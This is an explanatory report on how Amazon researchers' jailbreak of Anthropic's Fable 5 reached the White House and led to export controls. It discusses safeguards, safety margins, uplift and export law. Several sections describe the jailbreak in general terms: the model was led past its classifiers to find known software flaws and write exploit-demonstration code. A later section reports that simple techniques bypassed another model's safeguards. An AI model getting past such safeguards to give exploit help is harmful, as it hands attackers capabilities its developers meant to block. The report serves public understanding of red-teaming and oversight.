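# How private reports of frontier AI misuse reach governments and shape export controls

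## Who tests frontier models, and what export controls are

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department acted after officials learned that Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 had found a way past its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the licence requirement the first known US use of export-control powers against a particular frontier model.

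A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Private companies build these models, sell access to them over the internet and arrange much of the testing, so the first people to learn that a model has a dangerous ability, or that its protections have failed, often work outside government. Officials' response depends on who tells them, how much of the evidence they see and which legal powers they have. Export control is one such power, but it is awkward to use here because its rules were developed for goods and technical know-how that cross borders.

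### How developers guard a model

A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity work. A person who removed all of Fable 5's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5. Anthropic said that month that Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and than all but the most skilled human experts.

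Anthropic uses several layers of protection. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests. It runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. It also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards, and keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to do so. Anthropic concedes that each layer has holes, so it relies on the combination, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

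Cybersecurity requests are hard to judge because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A programmer who asks a model to find the flaws in a piece of software may want to repair them or to break in. Anthropic counts such requests as ambiguous, and a request to build a chain of working exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) as plainly harmful. Its classifiers block both. They also block some requests that are probably innocent, and Anthropic calls this band the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also turns away more honest users. Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much wider than in any earlier launch.

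A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. For example, it might get a model to point out flaws in a codebase but not to attack anything. A universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours, so an attacker can move from task to task without starting again. Anthropic also describes minor jailbreaks, which get a request past the classifiers but reach only the safety margin, where the answers are unlikely to hurt anyone.

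In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it suspected no provider could currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, that narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry, and that someone would probably find universal ones eventually. The company had an interest in saying so on the day of the order, and it was speaking for its competitors as well as itself. Still, the reasoning holds up without relying much on Anthropic's word. Classifiers make mistakes, attackers can keep rewording a request until one version gets through, and a classifier strict enough to miss nothing would block a lot of ordinary programming. If that is right, an official learns very little from hearing only that someone has jailbroken a model, and also needs to know how much the jailbreak unlocked and whether the user could have got the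 same help elsewhere.

### Who does the testing

A private evaluator is any non-government party that tests a model's capabilities or safeguards. These evaluators have very different relationships with the developer, which largely determine what they can see and whom they tell first. The pattern below is typical, but individual contracts vary.

| Private evaluator | Usual access | Usual first recipient of a finding |
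|---|---|---|
| Contracted tester | The model before release, on the developer's terms, sometimes with fewer safeguards | The developer |
| Non-profit | The model before release if the developer agrees, otherwise the public product | The developer, then the public as far as any agreement allows |
| Independent researcher | The public product | The developer's reporting channel, or the public |
| Cloud distributor | The model it resells to its own customers | The developer, as a business partner |
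| Customer | The product it pays for; a few selected customers get less guarded versions | The developer |
| Investor | What the company tells its shareholders; a stake alone brings no technical access | The company's management |
| Rival | The public product, bought like anyone else's | Its own managers |

Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company's own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute (a state testing body) and "multiple private third-party organizations", which Anthropic did not name, tried to break the model's safeguards. They spent thousands of hours in total, and by Anthropic's account none of them found a universal jailbreak. For independent researchers, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which outsiders report security flaws to the firms that can fix them. Developers also test their rivals' models. To find out whether the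 behaviour that Amazon had reported was specific to Fable 5, Anthropic tried the same tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and on Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

One firm can also belong in several rows. Amazon resells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, has invested in Anthropic, and builds its own models. A finding from such a firm may be sound, but an official who receives it can't infer the firm's motive from just one of its roles.

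No government appears in the table's last column. Officials learn of a private finding when the developer passes it on, the finder publishes it, or someone bypasses the developer and reports it to them directly. They can also test models themselves. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this testing. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. CAISI announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

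Those newer agreements cover tests both before and after release, and developers may hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers who have only the guarded product can't easily tell whether a model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. They can measure what the model is able to do with the safeguards off, then test how well the safeguards hold once they are back on. But CAISI made these agreements with developers, and they don't provide a reporting line for distributors or customers who find a flaw.

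### What an export is, and what a licence does

The US Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. Its main authority to do so is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which like CAISI is part of the department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

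The EAR cover a very wide range of items, but most of the time they don't require a licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, almost everything located in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so are American-made items anywhere in the world. Published information and software are among the exceptions. An exporter of an item subject to the EAR needs a licence only if another part of the regulations requires one, typically because the item is on the Commerce Control List or because of its destination, recipient or intended use.

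A licence is official permission to make an export that would otherwise be unlawful. It covers items that "cannot move freely without approval" (National Law Review). The applicant tells BIS what it wants to send and to whom, and BIS decides. For some categories BIS starts from a presumption of denial, so requiring a licence comes close to a ban.

The word "export" is broader in law than in ordinary speech. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers sending an item out of the United States by any means, including electronic transmission. It also covers releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Lawyers call this second kind of export a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.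 Suppose an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen on a temporary work visa. Under the law, the engineer has exported the design to India and may have needed a licence.

Whether that example counts as an export depends on the release. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange such information in speech or writing. Deemed exports do not include object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and that people can't readily read. The rule fits blueprints and laboratory visits well but hosted AI models much less clearly, because the user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as unsettled whether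 the provider has exported anything in that case.

### Rules and letters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a new licence requirement publicly or privately. It can publish an amendment to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, after which everyone who exports the item must comply. It can also send an is-informed letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Some sections of the EAR allow both methods. Section 744.22, for example, lets BIS inform exporters "individually by specific notice" or through a published amendment or notification.

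The is-informed letter is easy to confuse with other warning letters that BIS sends companies. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) sets out four types. In three of them, BIS asks the recipient to look harder at a customer or an order. Companies may regard these requests as suggestions, but BIS will hold it against a company later if it did nothing. The fourth, the is-informed letter, adds a licence requirement. BIS can send one only under a section of the EAR that permits it, and those sections concern dangerous uses and users. Section 744.22, for example, requires an unacceptable risk that the item will end up with military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries.

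In the best-known chip case, the US government informed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, by letter on 26 August 2022 that it needed a licence for any future exports of its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia, with immediate effect. The requirement became public because Nvidia had to warn its investors; WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022) quotes the company's filing with the US securities regulator. The legal basis was section 744.21, which concerns military end uses and end users, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter, September 2022* (2022). Six weeks later, on 7 October, BIS published a general rule on chip exports to China.

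The letter was quick and aimed at named products, while the rule was slower and bound the whole industry. A rule has to describe what it controls by some technical measure, so exporters can design around it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts that after the October rule, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. BIS had to tighten the controls the following year. A letter is harder to design around, but it may restrict one company and not its competitor. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023), said that some recipients found the letters unfair for this reason. The US chip industry's trade association objected that the letters had forced companies to halt sales before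 any rule existed. Commerce does not publish the letters, so outsiders can't check the government's reasoning.

### From finding to remedy

A private test result becomes a government decision through a finding, a report, a recipient, a government assessment, a legal instrument and a remedy, and information can be lost at every stage. The finding is the full evidence, including the prompts, the model's answers and the test conditions. The report is whatever part of that evidence the finder passes on, in writing or verbally. On 12 June Anthropic said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

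What happens next depends partly on who receives a report. A developer can repair its safeguards, CAISI can repeat the test, and BIS can restrict exports, but none of them can do the others' work. In June 2026 the report went to senior officials, according to press accounts that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) relies on. Somebody in government should then assess whether the result is real, how serious it is and whether other models can do the same. How thorough this assessment has to be depends on the power that officials intend to use. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the order to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

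Export law governs who may receive a technology, which limits how the government can respond to a jailbreak. Commerce restricted access by nationality, although a jailbreak works just as well for Americans. Anthropic had to fix the safeguards itself, and it trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them.

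## How Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached the White House

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by about 10 p.m. that Friday nobody could use it. Most of what the public knows about the days in between comes from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters, nearly all of whom were defending one side. The on-the-record accounts are a statement from Anthropic, a couple of sentences from an Amazon spokesperson, and a post on X giving the administration's case by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. As a result, the order itself is fairly well documented, but the phone calls before it are much less so.

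### What officials knew before the launch

The government expected the launch, and its own testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before. According to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, the company had told officials several times that it planned to release the model on 9 June, and they had not objected. Anthropic later made a stronger claim in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), saying it had the government's explicit approval.

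The Financial Times gives the most specific version, in an article that also ran in The Irish Times as *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. People close to the matter told its reporters that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch days before its release. They didn't name the agencies, but CAISI is the obvious candidate. If the account is right, one part of Commerce restricted the model shortly after another part had cleared it.

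It's unclear what approval would have meant, because the government had no settled procedure for giving it. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models before a wide release. The order gave officials 60 days to work out how to identify models that needed extra scrutiny, according to *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, The Spokesman-Review's reprint of a Washington Post article. The order contained no mechanism for stopping a release. Any clearance also depended on what testers had found by then. Officials who hear of a new jailbreak after a launch can change their minds without contradicting themselves, but having cleared the model makes it harder for them to blame Anthropic for launching it.

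Officials had also already been worried about who was using Mythos. *The week that changed AI*, a Fortune article by Herrera and Nolan (2026), reports that Anthropic gave the model to 12 American technology and financial firms in April, and then, in consultation with security agencies, to about 40 more US software companies. Several weeks before the June order, Anthropic sent the administration a list of 111 organisations that were due to get access, many of them abroad, and officials approved it. The company then disclosed that roughly 50 more already had access.

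White House officials told the Post that Anthropic took days to identify the additional recipients, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly cut that company off. A person close to Anthropic denied that Anthropic had withheld the name. Other outlets identified the company as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

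### From Amazon to the Treasury Secretary

When Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards that week, Amazon told Anthropic first, according to both Herrera and Nolan and the Financial Times. Neither report gives the day, but Amazon must have told Anthropic between Tuesday's launch and the first conversation that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had with officials, which most accounts put on Thursday 11 June.

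Reporters disagree about how Jassy came to raise Amazon's finding. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he brought it up on a scheduled call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent directly. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because AI-assisted cyberattacks could damage the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day.

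In Axios's account, Amazon acted more deliberately, calling administration officials on Thursday night to share an urgent report on how its researchers had accessed parts of Mythos that posed a national security threat. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) gives a third version, citing a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was responding to an administration request for feedback. The Financial Times dates Jassy's discussion with officials to Friday.

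These accounts are mostly compatible. Jassy could have made a remark on the scheduled call, phoned Bessent at the officials' suggestion, had his staff send the written report that evening and talked to officials again on Friday. The "request for feedback" might then refer only to the officials' advice to call Bessent. But this is a guess, and Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that it was unclear whether Amazon had tested Fable at the White House's request or on its own initiative.

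It would be useful to know whether Amazon volunteered its finding or was asked about it, because a company that only answers a question has done less to bring about an order. The two versions that make Amazon look least like an accuser both came from people familiar with the company. Amazon's spokesperson said that it's not uncommon for governments to seek the company's counsel on security risks and that it doesn't share the details, which is consistent with all three versions.

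Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs, and The Irish Times gives a similar account. If these accounts are right, Jassy warned about the whole industry using an example from one company, and the administration responded by restricting that company.

At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Three people familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett that other companies had raised concerns. Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) cites a Reuters source who described Jassy as one of several "tech leaders" who did so. None of these articles identifies the other companies or describes any tests they had run.

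The other companies' calls are difficult to weigh as evidence. Anthropic said it understood that officials had received one potential jailbreak. If that's correct, the other companies passed on worries, or perhaps repeated what they had heard about Amazon's test. Six firms calling within a day would alarm most officials, but six calls are much stronger evidence than one only if the callers had examined the model independently, and nobody has shown that they did.

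### Friday 12 June

By Friday morning the matter had reached top White House officials. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, called a meeting of senior officials. The table lists the rest of the day's events in US Eastern time.

| Time | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet; Bessent joins remotely on his way to Houston | Unnamed officials, in Cai and Haslett |
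| Morning | The administration asks Anthropic to send technical experts to Washington | One unnamed official, in The Spokesman-Review |
| About noon | Officials first ask for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A person close to Anthropic, in Cai and Haslett |
| 1 pm | The government tells Anthropic by phone that it has 90 minutes to take Fable and Mythos down | An Anthropic source, in Axios |
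| By about 1:15 pm | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials, in what becomes a series of three calls | A person close to Anthropic for the time, and two unnamed officials for the number of calls, in Cai and Haslett |
| 5:21 pm | The letter imposing export controls arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable | Axios |

Reporters describe one technical check on Amazon's findings before the order. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, about them, and that officials felt they had "proof". The official didn't say what the agency had examined or what it was proof of. Anthropic disputed that the technique gave attackers anything new, and the NSA could have confirmed that the technique worked without settling that question.

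Amodei himself spoke on the calls with about half a dozen senior officials, including Bessent, Cairncross and Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, joined some of them. Amodei assumed there had been a misunderstanding and argued that this jailbreak was narrow, not universal. He asked for more time and information, and did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", according to a senior White House official.

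People on the two sides give conflicting accounts of that afternoon. The senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours" to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said that nobody had begged or asked, and that officials had declared a 90-minute deadline without explaining the threat. The two sides also disagreed about where Amodei had been at noon. Officials said someone had told them that he was at a wellness retreat, and an Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false". The person close to Anthropic said the company had offered other senior leaders until he was free.

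The times in the table explain some of the disagreement. A deadline given at 1 pm expired at 2:30, and the letter came almost three hours later. So officials and Anthropic could have talked for about four hours, mostly after the deadline had passed. It's harder to explain an official's claim to Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours "early Friday". If officials first asked for Amodei around noon, any earlier talks must have been with other people at the company.

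The Decoder instead reports that the 90 minutes ran from the letter, which would mean Anthropic had until about 6:50 pm and missed the deadline by about three hours. The 1 pm version looks better supported, although it seems to come from people close to Anthropic. The Decoder was summarising other outlets, including Axios, whose own article says the deadline was given in the 1 pm call, and Herrera and Nolan also place it before the letter. The difference matters for judging the government's conduct, because a deadline running from the call would be an ultimatum issued before any legal order existed, rather than a short time to obey one.

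Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Lutnick signed the letter. He warned of criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply, according to a copy Bloomberg obtained. Officials had by then decided to ask Trump to authorise the controls, The Spokesman-Review reported. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, so the company had to infer from its own information that Amazon's report was the likely basis.

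Anthropic knew about the jailbreak because Amazon had told it, but it may have had no warning of the order. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable a national security threat. The two sides disagree about when the administration first threatened export controls. The White House told Axios that it had done so a couple of weeks before, over the telecoms company. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had cut off that firm without any such threat, and a person close to Anthropic told the Post that the first threat came on Friday. The Post's White House sources said that officials had begun to consider controls weeks earlier, but officials could have done that without telling Anthropic, so the Post's reporting doesn't settle which side is right.

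### Why officials issued the order

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* described the order's proximate cause as still "hotly debated" later that month. Several of the reported causes probably contributed. Officials already distrusted Anthropic over access to Mythos, and some already wanted export controls. Amazon's report gave them a reason to act that day. Amodei could probably still have prevented the order by withdrawing Fable, but he did not.

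Sacks made the administration's public case in a post on Saturday 13 June. He said it was what he believed to be true after conversations inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the guardrails that separate the consumer model from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. Officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused because he did not think the flaw was serious.

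Sacks considered this indefensible from a company that had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He accused Anthropic of putting the consumer product ahead of safety. He also said the administration had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable back on general release as soon as Anthropic had fixed it.

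Unnamed officials made much the same complaint more harshly. One told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and distributed the model anyway. The senior White House official told Cai and Haslett that colleagues had heard Amodei compare the dangers of his technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled that he would not take a model down over a known flaw. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a Fox Business article, quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness."

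This is a reasonable criticism of Anthropic, because a company that calls an unguarded model too dangerous for the public can't dismiss a way around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. If that was true, leaving Fable online while engineers worked on a repair added little danger. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided it did so through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

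Some of the officials' charges are weaker than others. They accused Anthropic of failing to honour the executive order of 2 June, but the government had 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review process, so there was no finished process to follow on 9 June. The Decoder argues more mildly that Anthropic probably annoyed the administration by publicly welcoming the order and then launching before the reviews existed. The officials were right that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible, but the same complaint would apply equally to its competitors.

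The dispute over Mythos access explains features of the order that Amazon's finding can't. Amazon had reported a way around Fable's safeguards, but Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic had never released to the public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so officials may have seen no sense in controlling only one of them. But Lutnick also based the restrictions on nationality, which makes more sense as a response to foreign access than to a jailbreak. And an official told the Post that before lifting the controls, the administration wanted Anthropic to account for everyone who had received Mythos, as well as to strengthen Fable. Together, these details suggest that the access dispute influenced what officials did.

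It doesn't explain why the White House acted on 12 June, since Anthropic had already cut off the South Korean telecoms company by then. In the Semafor article *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter, who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which organisation this was or how it got in. It may have been the telecoms company, described more vaguely, or this may have been a separate incident. Nolan, citing Semafor, wrote that the suspected group had used the jailbreak that Amazon found, but Albergotti did not report that. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

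The intelligence agencies' earlier lobbying may explain why officials chose export controls and how they imposed them so fast. One official told the Post that the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had pushed to go ahead with controls after the access dispute, while others in the administration cautioned against so drastic a step. According to Herrera and Nolan, who cite the Post, the NSA was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's launch. So the administration was already debating a proposal when Amazon's report arrived, and the report seems to have settled the debate within a day. The NSA also checked Amazon's findings, and because it had reportedly been asking for controls beforehand, it was not a neutral reviewer, though that doesn't make its check wrong.

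The evidence that the Pentagon dispute contributed to the June order is more circumstantial. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, the first time the government had done that to a US business, and Anthropic sued. Sacks and a White House official both said the dispute had nothing to do with the order. But as the order made news, Hegseth posted that every passing day proved his department right to have thrown Anthropic out of its building. *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, an article in The Atlantic, argued it was hard to imagine the administration doing this to any other major AI company. The Commerce Department did not restrict OpenAI's leading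 models, although the Financial Times described their capabilities as comparable.

An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had passed the bar that Mythos set. Officials who believed this had a non-political reason to single out Anthropic, even if they were wrong about the other models. Political hostility also doesn't fit well with events in the spring, when both sides described their meetings about Mythos as productive and officials approved the list of 111 organisations. Hostility may have affected how patient officials were with Amodei on Friday afternoon, but nobody outside those calls can tell how much.

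Officials put more weight on Amodei's response than on any other cause. "The crux of the issue was the lack of seriousness", a person familiar with the government's thinking told Cai and Haslett, adding that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause access. According to Shortform's (2026) summary, Sacks later gave a similar account on the All-In podcast, saying that Anthropic had shown poor judgement first over the Mythos access list and then over the jailbreak. This account is convenient for officials because it makes the company responsible for an unprecedented order. It is also damaging, because it implies that another developer with the same flaw and a more accommodating chief executive might have kept its model on the market, or at least avoided a federal order.

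Still, the claim is plausible. Officials had nothing to gain that afternoon from controls on a model that Anthropic had already switched off, except perhaps over Mythos. Security experts told the Financial Times that repairing this kind of flaw takes weeks, so in practice "fix it or withdraw it" left Amodei only the option of withdrawing it. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, considered Amazon's finding worthless and the order absurd, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down. He argued that a government that asserts an emergency deserves some deference at first, and that its claims can be properly scrutinised afterwards.

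## How serious the finding was, and how severity can be scored

Amodei told officials on 12 June that Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak, but the officials thought any way around Fable 5's safeguards was serious. Few people could check either claim because Amazon's report was private. According to Anthropic, Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

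Amazon and Anthropic had the report, and Anthropic went through it with the government in the weeks after the order. Anthropic had also sent it privately to Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, who wrote in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. So most of what the public knew in June about the report's contents came from Anthropic or from a reviewer Anthropic had chosen. Techzine, in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was "minor" at most, but admitted knowing very little about the specifics.

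According to Moussouris, the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. This is a sensible way to test a safeguard, because the researchers know what there is to find and can tell at once whether the model has found it. But it's a poor measure of danger, because an attacker could already look up the catalogued flaws, and the test can't show whether the model would have found a flaw that nobody knew about.

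### What other models could do

Anthropic wrote that when it tried the report's tasks on other models, many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. It also wrote that every model it tested could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. The eight it named for this task were those three, GPT-5.4, and the older or smaller Claude models Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

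Anthropic made this comparison to measure uplift, which is what a model lets a user do beyond what other available tools already allow. If an attacker with a working jailbreak for Fable 5 could have got the same list of flaws and the same code from Kimi K2.7, the jailbreak gives him no uplift, and blocking it would not reduce what he can do.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but others could check it because the government had the report and the models in the comparison were already on the market.

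The comparison's bigger weakness is that it covers only the tasks in Amazon's report, which seem to have been easy. Tasks that every model can complete don't distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. If the same technique also worked on difficult code, Fable might find flaws that none of the other models could, and the jailbreak would provide real uplift. Anthropic stated that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it did not describe any trials on harder targets. It also gave no success rates. One model might find a flaw on its first attempt and another on its twentieth, and that difference would matter to an attacker scanning thousands of programs.

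Uplift also depends on when it is measured. By September the Chinese developer Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) found that the model could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The paper was published for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu.

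If they are right, a Fable jailbreak that let people build complete exploits would give attackers less uplift now than in June, even though attackers as a group can do more. Uplift is the right measure of what one more jailbreak adds, but a developer who relied on it alone could excuse almost any failure by pointing to the rival with the weakest safeguards.

### How experts and officials read it

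Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that the technique was a bypass. She argued that defenders need to be able to ask a model to fix the bugs in a file, which requires the model to find them first, and to have it explain why the fixes matter and write tests confirming that they work.

Anthropic also wrote of code that demonstrated an exploit, while Moussouris wrote of scripts for testing patches, which the researchers produced through several manual steps. These may well be the same thing, since testing a patch usually requires trying to exploit the flaw. The same script could therefore help a defender or an attacker.

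Fable did under one request what it had refused under another, so it's hard to agree that nothing failed. Moussouris's argument that the failure mattered little is more convincing. She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only make the model worse for defenders.

She knows the subject well and already had a firm view about export controls on security tools. She served on the US expert group that spent years renegotiating part of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international export control agreement. Its 2013 wording on "intrusion software" had accidentally covered ordinary defensive work such as reporting vulnerabilities. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee.

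The administration objected to the reviewer on political grounds. An unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat" (Kahn, 2026, *'Fix this code'*). Her politics have no bearing on whether Haiku 4.5 can reproduce the code. Officials could more reasonably have objected that Anthropic chose its own reviewer and that a second expert should have read the report.

Moussouris also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised it, and about 100 security professionals from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe had signed by 15 June. According to Kahn, the signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding flaws and turning them into working attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They wrote that AI had been finding bugs and producing exploits at superhuman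 levels since the previous year. They warned that taking the best models away from defenders was dangerous while Chinese models were improving quickly.

Moussouris says her colleagues who signed the letter had not read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore evidence about what AI models can do in general, and doesn't independently confirm that this finding was harmless.

Without safeguards, Mythos was ahead of its competitors, though not by much at attacking a corporate network. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos line, on two simulated attacks. One was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take human experts about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and a version of GPT-5.5 also completed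 it in its best run. The other simulated an industrial control system. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no other model had ever succeeded.

Officials based their argument mainly on the abilities the safeguard was meant to block. Sacks complained that the bypass breached the barrier between a consumer product and Mythos's unrestricted abilities. On this view, once the barrier has failed, the government shouldn't have to wait for someone to get something terrible through it before acting. The institute's results give this argument some force because they show that those abilities were unusual. But officials have not publicly shown that Amazon's technique could reach them, and their statements about the National Security Agency's check don't establish whether it could.

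### The margin and the core

Anthropic answered the barrier argument by pointing to its safety margin, the band of probably innocent requests that its classifiers block on purpose. Someone who gets one of these requests through has bypassed a safeguard but is still some way from obtaining dangerous help. Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the safeguard without getting close to such help.

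In early July Anthropic published the categories it uses to decide where a request falls:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, breaking into systems, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known defenders |
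| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The categories account for uplift, so finding a vulnerability is low-risk if other models could also have found it and high-risk if not. If Anthropic's comparison is sound, the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report belong in the low-risk category, inside the margin.

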